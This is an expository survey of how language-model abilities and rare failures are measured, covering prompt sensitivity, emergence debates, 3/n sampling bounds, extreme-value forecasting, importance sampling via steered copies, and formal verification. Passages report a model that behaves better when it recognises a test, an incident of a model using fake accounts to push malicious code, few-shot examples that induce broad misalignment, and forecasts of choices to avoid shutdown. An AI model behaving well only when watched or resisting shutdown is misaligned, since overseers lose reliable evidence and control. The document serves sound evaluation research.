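A proof can sometimes cover a whole family of prompts. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask a question and then repeat the same assertion N times. They proved that the model's next-token probabilities approach fixed values as N grows. Roughly, attention takes weighted averages, and each added copy moves an average less than the copy before. If the limiting probabilities still favour the original answer, further repetition beyond some point will not change it. The proof assumes an unlimited context window and a particular way of encoding token positions. It also covers only verbatim repetition, so a different argument for the asserted answer might still succeed.

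### When the prompt contains the work

Finding a prompt that elicits an ability is trivial if any prompt is allowed, because the prompt can state the answer. The tester therefore has to choose one prompt before drawing the questions. This keeps the answers out of the prompt, but the prompt can still help the model in other ways.

A prompt can raise a score by making one response more common whatever the question. GPT-3 could reject nonsense questions if the prompt told it to, which looked like an ability to recognise nonsense. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also tried a prompt of this kind on sensible questions. GPT-3 sometimes answered them with "Yo be real", the reply meant for nonsense, and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. Some of its apparent skill was probably just a greater tendency to reject any question, which only a test with both kinds of question can detect.

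Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) take the objection further in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, arguing that whoever writes the examples has already done the generalising. They give the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which the base version of LLaMA 3 70B completes correctly with 12. The idea of adding one to every sum came from the prompt's writer. On their account, models use the context to select relevant patterns from training and extrapolate from them, but cannot determine on their own which generalisation a new situation requires.

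They are right about who invented the rule, but the prompt never states it. Infinitely many other rules fit two sums, so the model still has to infer the intended one and apply it to new numbers. Bonial and colleagues themselves describe a test in which models saw one definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles" (to indulge in frivolity), and then correctly interpreted new uses of it, though the prompt did not contain those interpretations.

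The best evidence for Bonial and colleagues' view is that models become less accurate when a familiar task changes slightly, such as when sums switch to base 9, though they still do better than chance. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Bonial and colleagues accept that their account would be incomplete if a model kept succeeding where patterns from training could not help. Models have since solved long-open mathematical problems, for which no user could have shown them a worked solution. How much this counts against the account depends on how those systems worked, because Bonial and colleagues exclude agents and systems with tools from their claim.

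### Emergent abilities without examples

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tried to remove the prompt's help altogether. Most reports of emergent abilities relied on few-shot prompts, and some models also had instruction tuning, so a high score could reflect either. A base model without examples has neither advantage:

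| | No examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | The model's unaided score | Adds in-context learning |
| **Instruction-tuned model** | Adds training to follow instructions | Adds both |

Lu and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. *Linkpost*, a forum post about the study, lists 18 models, from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, and 22 tasks. Earlier work had called 14 of the tasks emergent, but only two still were once examples and instruction tuning were accounted for. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, identify these as Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language. On the rest, models without examples did only marginally better than guessing. Strict scoring doesn't explain this, because correct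 answers in different words could also count.

Instruction-tuned models did many of the tasks without examples, but these were largely the same tasks that base models could do with examples. Lu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without explicit examples, and that the supposed emergent abilities are a mixture of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge.

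These results measure zero-shot ability, so a failure doesn't rule out an ability that could be elicited in another way. A base model may fail a question asked without examples only because it doesn't recognise what the user wants, as seems to have happened with GPT-3 on translation.

Brown and colleagues' results also include a counterexample. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rises from 1.4% at 13 billion parameters to 34.2% at 175 billion. Their search of the training data makes memorization an unlikely explanation, and addition is not really linguistic knowledge.

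The jumps in performance also remain, because the 2022 definition of emergence allows examples in the prompt, and smaller models had failed even with them. Bonial and colleagues describe the explanation as in-context learning becoming more powerful with scale until it is good enough for a particular task. That may well be right, but it does not explain why in-context learning becomes good enough at one size and not another.

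Berti and colleagues object that newer models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, may have made the findings out of date. They note that o3 scored 87.7% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Because such models are trained extensively after pretraining, their scores are weak evidence about base models. But the scores do raise a problem for the theory. If success without examples counts as in-context learning triggered by an instruction, the theory needs a way to distinguish such learning from ordinary problem-solving.

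### Whether instruction tuning adds abilities

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2, and compared them with the original base models, prompted with examples. For LLaMA-2 13B, the main model in the study, the tuned and base models' scores were significantly correlated across tasks. On six BIG-Bench tasks, three of them previously called emergent, the tuned versions solved nothing that the base model could not solve with examples. Both kinds of model also did worse when neutral labels such as "Input 1" replaced "Premise" and "Hypothesis".

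The researchers conclude that pretraining data limits both kinds of model in the same way. The correlation is weak evidence, because some tasks are easier than others for nearly every model, so even two unrelated models could show a correlation. The matching results on BIG-Bench are more convincing but cover only six tasks. The models were also small and lacked the reinforcement learning that produced later reasoning models.

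In one variant, the researchers trained models to write worked examples for a task before answering it, then gave those examples to the base model. They report that this generalized to new tasks. So a person doesn't always have to write the examples a model needs.

### From needing examples to being safe

The study by Lu and colleagues became widely known for a claim about safety. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) announced that language models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Tayyar Madabushi, in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, explains the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

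1. Base models can do the supposedly emergent tasks only with examples.
2. Instruction-tuned models do them by the same mechanism, with instructions in place of examples.
3. Models are therefore following examples and instructions, not reasoning.
4. A system that only follows instructions has no autonomy, so it will not unexpectedly do something dangerous, and it poses no existential threat.

The claim about base models holds for most of the tasks tested, though not for three-digit addition. The overlap between tasks fits the claim about a shared mechanism, but two different mechanisms could produce the same overlap.

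The conclusion that models do not reason is much weaker. Examples show what kind of answer the user wants, but they rarely contain the solution to the next problem. A prompt with fifty solved sums does not include the answer to the fifty-first, so the model still has to work it out. A model that needs in-context learning may therefore also be reasoning.

How well a test supports a conclusion about safety depends on how much the instruction specifies. A user who asks for a plan to double a company's profits states a goal and leaves the steps to the model. Users can leave more unspecified with a more capable model, so more of its behaviour is something nobody specifically asked for. Instructions can also reach a model through documents, tools and the output of other models.

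The need for examples does little to prevent misuse, because users supply them anyway. In its announcement, the university advises people to provide examples for all but the simplest tasks. Anyone who can write or copy ten examples can use an ability that requires ten. What people could do with a model depends on the abilities they can elicit, which a zero-shot test can badly underestimate.

Lu and colleagues don't deny that people can misuse the technology. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all" and pointed to fake news. In a forum reply, Tayyar Madabushi attributed a report of GPT deceiving its users to careful prompt engineering rather than an active attempt to deceive. Even if he is right, some prompts still produce the behaviour. His explanation would be reassuring only if such prompts were rare in ordinary use.

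"Predictable" is the hardest part of the claim to defend, because seemingly irrelevant details of the prompt can change both a model's accuracy and its behaviour.

### Order, format and wording

According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), details such as punctuation, capital letters, bullet points and the order of the examples can matter. *Promptception* (2025) cites early studies, from 2024, that reported differences of up to 40% from formatting alone and up to 45% from rewording. Yet Webson and Pavlick found in 2022 that performance could stay high even when the instructions made no sense.

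Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how experimenters score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. If the expected answer is "car" and a reworded prompt produces "automobile", exact matching marks a correct answer wrong. Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers causes similar problems. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less between templates and the models' rankings were more consistent. The paper concludes that modern models are less sensitive to prompt wording than people had thought.

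A model that does well with typical prompts can still fail badly with a few. If it scores 80% with eleven templates and 40% with a twelfth, its average is still 77%. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes research in which even strong models did substantially worse with the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and it was often hard to predict which prompt that would be. The paper also reviews other work in which adding a space or a polite phrase changed some predictions.

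The examples can have even larger effects in small models. Liu gave base models eight labelled examples followed by descriptions of dogs, and varied how many of the labels were "cat". With seven "cat" labels, Qwen3-8B still preferred "dog" for 42% of the dogs, and with eight it never did. It was the largest of the six models and fell the most, from 86% with balanced labels, mostly because it had started as the most accurate. Instruction-tuned models lost 52 to 87 points with plain prompts. Putting the prompt into the usual chat format reduced the loss to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B, although the benefit varied between model families.

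The type of question also matters. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) notes that models' answers to survey questions about politics and values can change with the question's wording and with the order and labels of the options. A single survey score is therefore poor evidence of a stable political view. The same paper cites advice to report results across several plausible formats rather than one, which would also help with factual tests.

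Newer models' performance seems to vary less when prompts are reworded in ordinary ways, at least when the scoring accepts equivalent answers. The evidence does not show that size alone makes a model less sensitive to wording, and it gives little reason to expect that the worst prompts no longer hurt performance.

### Examples that change conduct elsewhere

A developer who wants to show that a model will never behave in some harmful way has to show that no prompt produces the behaviour. No number of good results can prove this, because a single prompt that produces the behaviour would refute it, and that prompt may be about a different subject.

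Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight examples of bad advice on one narrow subject and then asked 64 broader questions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it was acceptable conduct) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so the researchers also reported results for 35 questions with no such connection. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates of misaligned answers on those 35 were:

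| Subject of the eight bad answers | Presented as examples of the assistant's answers | Quoted as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 31.4% | 1.4% |

In one case, the model told a user who asked about loneliness after moving abroad to cut off their social support. When the same examples of bad advice appeared as quoted documents, it suggested gradually learning the language and building a community. Across all 64 questions, the two presentations differed by 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports. Ten different sets of examples gave differences from 11 to 44 points, so the effect did not depend on a single set. In a related test, safe advice of matching length produced no misaligned answers.

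Examples that stated false beliefs but were not dangerous also produced a difference, of 16.4 points in Gemini and 12.5 in Grok 4.1. Human raters, who did not know which condition an answer came from, confirmed the main contrasts. They judged 31.3% of a sample of answers given after the financial examples to be misaligned, compared with 27.5% for the automatic judge.

The Bayesian account of in-context learning offers a possible explanation. Eight reckless answers about money are evidence that the task is to give reckless financial advice, but also that it is to give reckless advice in general. A model that gives the broader task enough weight will give reckless advice on other subjects too. The researchers point out that ordinary instruction-following would predict much the same pattern, and their experiments don't identify the mechanism.

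GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show the effect, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker one with false beliefs. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. With the financial examples, Gemini showed the strongest effect at two to eight, and the effect faded in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Differences in post-training seem a more likely cause of the variation between models than size, though the comparison can't separate them.

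For the models that showed no effect, the result covers only the prompts tried. With Gemini, for example, a tester who had used only the quoted documents would have found misaligned answers about 1% of the time and had no reason to expect 30% from the same text in another form.

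## What sampling can establish about rare behaviour

No number of clean tests can prove that a model never misbehaves, but a random sample can limit how often it does. Suppose the model fails on a share p of prompts. A tester who draws n prompts independently will then see no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

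$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were higher, a set of 10,000 tests would have no failures less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

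| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If a behaviour never appears in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. The rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Raising the confidence to 99% only raises the bound to about 4.6/n, whereas halving the bound at the same confidence takes twice as many tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

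### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. In practice the two differ, because test writers invent prompts, users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts until one works. If the tests represented 99% of real use well and the model failed on 5% of the rest, that remaining 1% would cause 500,000 failures in a billion uses, more than the bound from 10,000 tests without a failure allows. The draws must also be independent. Ten thousand prompts made by rewording a hundred questions may carry much less information than 10,000 unrelated ones.

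The bound also assumes that every failure is recognised. If the judge catches only a share s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles it. The judge is often another language model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of easy questions, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 then rechecked those marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly right. Such a check can show that a judge is too strict. Bounding a rare failure requires rechecking the answers marked as fine, because every missed failure counts as a clean test.

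The bound also applies only to the model and settings that were sampled. By the time Kelly and colleagues ran their evaluation, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was routing its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the older model out. Its users could have been switched to a different model without changing anything themselves. Repairing a model after a failure also changes it. Rerunning the old prompts then shows little, because the repair may work only on those prompts. The repaired model needs new tests.

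### Right once and right every time

Humanity's First Exam shows how much an average can hide. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the versions in a group differ only in details such as names, order or layout. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. If c of the six are right, the probability that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

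$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

One wrong answer in six lowers this from 100% to 33%. Multiplying the results for the four versions estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right. The last column below is my own calculation of that figure if every answer independently had the same chance of being right.

| Model | Single answers right | All 16 right | All 16, if errors were independent |
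|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% when all 16 had to be right. Independent errors would have produced a much larger drop, but each model's errors were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Repeating a question therefore yields less information than asking a new one, and each model's 3,264 answers provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

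Rewording a question was almost like asking a new one. Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% is only slightly above the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four versions were unrelated. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any error had errors on just one version. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused very few errors. A model can thus answer one question correctly every time and fail on a nearly identical one.

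The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't measure failure rates on everyday questions. Four people answered each original question, and 91% of their answers were right.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A pass or a fail is a crude measure of a prompt. A model may pass a test although a repeat would fail one time in 50, or one time in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore use the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled response to a given prompt shows the behaviour in question. Writing pᵢ for the elicitation probability of prompt i, they define three kinds of risk for n prompts:

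- Worst-query risk is the largest pᵢ among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose pᵢ exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when every prompt gets one response, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

They can differ a lot. Here are two invented sets of 1,000 prompts:

| Prompts | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | Aggregate risk |
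|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 at 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 63% |
| One at 60%, the rest at zero | 60% | 0.1% | 60% |

The aim is to forecast these risks for far more prompts than anyone has tested. The method works like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in a test set, say of 1,000.
2. Rank the prompts. The highest value is roughly what to expect as the maximum among 1,000 prompts, and the tenth highest is roughly what to expect among 100.
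3. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line amounts to a power law,

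$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

with c and k fitted to the data. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 32,000 (10⁻⁴·⁵). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4.5, a factor of 0.75, and each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by the same factor:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Worst elicitation probability |
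|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.9 | 1 in 79 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. Forecasts started from 100 to 1,000 prompts. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast missed:

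| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Bell curve through all |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, up to 90,000 prompts | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, up to 500,000 prompts | 20 | 320 |

The aggregate risk figures are for forecasts from 1,000 prompts. The bell curve does badly because it is fitted mostly to ordinary prompts, which contain little information about extreme prompts.

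For forecasts from 900 test prompts to 90,000, 86% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The average miss was a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of those errors probably concern tiny probabilities, since the average error was under two percentage points. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time.

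Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute, as a stand-in for giving dangerous instructions. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 full responses per prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in them, and its forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. The method also worked for forecasting how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose answers such as avoiding being switched off. These forecasts were for the worst of many thousands of standing instructions of the kind developers give a model for their own products. That test used artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model's choices there may not match what it would do in practice.

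The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but could not check it, and a line through ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample. They also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so the method accounts for more uses but not for changes in how people use the model.

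### Sampling from an altered copy

Estimating a small elicitation probability by brute force is slow. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries will find none 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sample from a copy of the model that they have deliberately made less safe, then correct for the alteration. This is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling:

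1. Record the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, and take the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model runs makes harmful responses more common.
2. Keep the copy close to the original, either by blending the two models' next-token probabilities or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. Use a small share of the prompts to choose the best settings.
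3. Draw k responses from the copy and have a judge mark each as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
4. Weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

For a prompt c and responses x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm} \mid c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{P_{\text{copy}}(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i).$$

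Suppose the copy gives a harmful response half the time and the original once in 10,000. In the simplest case, every harmful response has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Of 500 responses from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's true rate. In practice, weights vary from response to response. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful response that the copy almost never gives, most estimates will be too low, so the copy has to stay close to the original.

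On five open models, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per prompt mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that weighted sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, with the biggest advantage where the behaviour was rarest. The agreement has been checked only where ordinary sampling found at least one harmful response. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible amount of ordinary sampling to confirm.

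The ordinary samples are interesting in their own right. Angell and colleagues asked each model 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get round its safety training:

| Model | Parameters | Questions with a harmful answer when taking the likeliest token each time | Questions with at least one in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
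| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model can look safe because each question gets only one answer. But the last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which was also a language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of questions, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

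Like scores, these small probabilities can depend on a prompt's wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Even a precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be useless for another.

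To estimate risk over many prompts, the researchers used 30% of the 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This is much easier than forecasting real use, because a random split puts versions of the same question in both sets, and the larger set is only about twice the size of the smaller one.

The method requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. It also relies on the judge to detect harmful responses, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce some that the judge would miss. Their experiments cover single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

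### Estimates without access to the weights

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's responses. Their method, RareTrap, searches for rare behaviour in stages and keeps track of how rare each stage is:

1. Draw 200 random numbers and convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the internal representation of tokens in a small open model such as Qwen3-0.6B. This defines an exact distribution of prompts.
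2. Send 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test and rank the responses by severity, for example by length.
3. Keep the worst 10%. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accept a change only if the response is still at least that severe. This produces another set of about 1,000.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of a set reaches the target severity. Each stage multiplies the probability by 0.1, and the last stage multiplies it by the share that reached the target.

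One experiment measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would produce 20,000 tokens or more. The cut-offs for the worst 10% were 878 tokens, then 1,719, then 8,118. In the fourth set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

$$0.1^3 \times 0.335 = 0.000335,$$

or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 responses. Random prompts would have taken about 30,000 responses to turn up ten such cases. The saving shrinks quickly for more common behaviour. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, and the 1,900 responses used to find this would have included about 25 cases under plain random sampling. Where more than 10% of prompts cause the behaviour, RareTrap stops after 200 random prompts anyway.

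The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In each case, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, though not every individual run did. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities this comparison covered.

The prompts are the main limitation. Prompts made of random tokens are mostly nonsense, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety filter initially blocked 73% of them. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how common a behaviour is in real use. The figures are most useful for comparing models on the same prompts. The two behaviours tested, very long and very repetitive responses, are also much easier to score than harmful advice, since a program can measure length and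 repetition exactly.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt or its surroundings suggests a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If recognition has nothing to do with how risky the prompt is, only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests provide any evidence, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. For a model that recognises a share a of tests but never mistakes real use for one, it is

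$$\frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

If the model recognises every test, there is no bound at all.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer models behaved better than an older one in replays of a security incident, but also more often said that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The news site XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and the developer, Anthropic, disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. Both explanations predict the same test results but very different behaviour in use.

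A model may recognise a test without saying so, so discarding every test in which a model mentions being tested could still leave some that it recognised. Such remarks also don't reliably identify tests, because some models say they are in a simulation during real use, according to UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The institute advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour in the same circumstances deserves less weight, because a model that is safe only in tests would behave just as well.

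Training can cause a similar problem even if the model never recognises a test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a broader doubt in October 2026 about whether the methods behind Anthropic's safety claims would detect a higher level of risk (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

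The 3/n bound relies on a known chance of detection: if a tester draws n prompts at random, a failure rate of 3/n would show up 95% of the time. When an assessment combines many kinds of test with expert judgement, nobody can calculate that chance, so finding no failures doesn't establish a bound.

### Whether model size changes the bounds

The 3/n bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so 10,000 clean tests give the same bound for a model of any size. But a model that uses ten times as many parameters for each token needs about ten times as much compute per test, if its responses are equally long. The same compute then allows about a tenth as many tests, which makes the bound about ten times looser.

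The true failure rate can change with size, but training seems to matter at least as much. In Angell's experiments, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to more questions than the 8-billion-parameter one. But Olmo and Qwen, which both have 7 billion parameters, differed by 46 percentage points after 10,000 samples. Eshra's experiments included two 14-billion-parameter models, with prompts from the same source. Phi-4-reasoning produced at least 20,000 tokens on every prompt tried, while Qwen3-14B did so on about 0.4%.

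On Humanity's First Exam, the cheapest and fastest models were usually the least consistent, but Gemini 4 Neon did better than Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of size. With more reasoning effort and no change in size, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right on 68% of groups, up from 35%.

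A bound applies only to the model that was sampled, so a bound for a small model does not carry over to a larger one, even in the same family. The tail forecasts are also limited to one model, because they extrapolate only to larger numbers of prompts. Anthropic's report also lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies with scale as a possibility. A developer could fit a trend to failure rates across several model sizes, but each model would need its own sample, and a trend based on small models would be least reliable if the change were sudden. For a single prompt, a mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling and give exact bounds, though the work required depends on the size of the model.

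## What can be proved about a large model

A sampling bound always leaves room for failures that are rarer than the bound. Formal verification aims to remove that room by proving a claim about every prompt in a stated set. If D is the set, M(x) the model's response to prompt x, and R the property, the claim is

$$\text{for every } x \in D:\ M(x) \text{ has property } R.$$

This form suits a model that always picks the likeliest token. A model that draws tokens at random gives every token some probability, however small, so almost any response is possible and a claim with "never" in it is nearly always false. For such a model the claim has to limit a probability instead:

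$$\text{for every } x \in D:\ P(\text{the response to } x \text{ lacks } R) \le \varepsilon.$$

In both versions, R must be checkable by an oracle, a fixed procedure that takes a response and returns yes or no. *A Performant Prototype Rewriting Primitive for Coq* (Gross, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023), a paper on proof software, suggests some candidates for R, including that a model correctly completes every arithmetic expression of up to 20 characters and that every response ends within 32,000 tokens.

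The usual argument that such proofs are out of reach goes like this:

1. There are far too many prompts to try them all.
2. A checker that only sends prompts and reads responses may have to try them all.
3. A proof therefore has to examine the model's parameters.
4. The length of such a proof grows with the number of parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions.

The number of possible prompts depends on a model's vocabulary and context window, not on its number of parameters. All eight GPT-3 models had the same vocabulary and context window, so the smallest accepts as many different prompts as the largest, which has 1,400 times as many parameters.

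### The number of prompts

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, the number of full-length prompts is

$$50{,}257^{2{,}048} \approx 10^{9{,}628}.$$

Exhaustive testing becomes impractical long before that. At a thousand prompts a second, testing every two-token prompt would take 29 days, and testing every three-token prompt would take about 4,000 years.

Choosing prompts more cleverly doesn't help in the worst case. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that a checker limited to querying the model needs a number of queries proportional to the size of D. Suppose the checker has tried every prompt but one and found no violation. A model that behaves well on every prompt would have given the same answers as one that misbehaves only on the last, so the checker has to try that prompt to tell them apart.

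A large network could have just one bad prompt, since it has more than enough capacity to store one. A full-length prompt takes about 32,000 bits to write down, which is tiny compared with 175 billion parameters.

The lower bound applies only to checkers that treat the model as a black box. Someone who can see how a thing works can settle any number of cases together, without testing each one. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

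To verify a model's behaviour on a set of prompts, a checker needs a compact account of what the model does with those prompts, as well as a compact description of the set. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that verification becomes feasible when the set has a compact description, such as a grammar. Such a description can't be enough on its own, since "all strings of up to 2,048 tokens" is a compact description too.

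### The number of parameters

Gross and colleagues report that verification projects typically need 10 to 100 lines of proof for every line of program, and that the largest in 2023 had a little over a million lines. "Wildly extrapolating" from these projects, they estimated that a proof about a large language model would take 10¹² to 10¹³ lines. They seem to have counted each parameter as a line of program, since 175 billion parameters times 10 to 100 gives 1.75 × 10¹² to 1.75 × 10¹³ lines.

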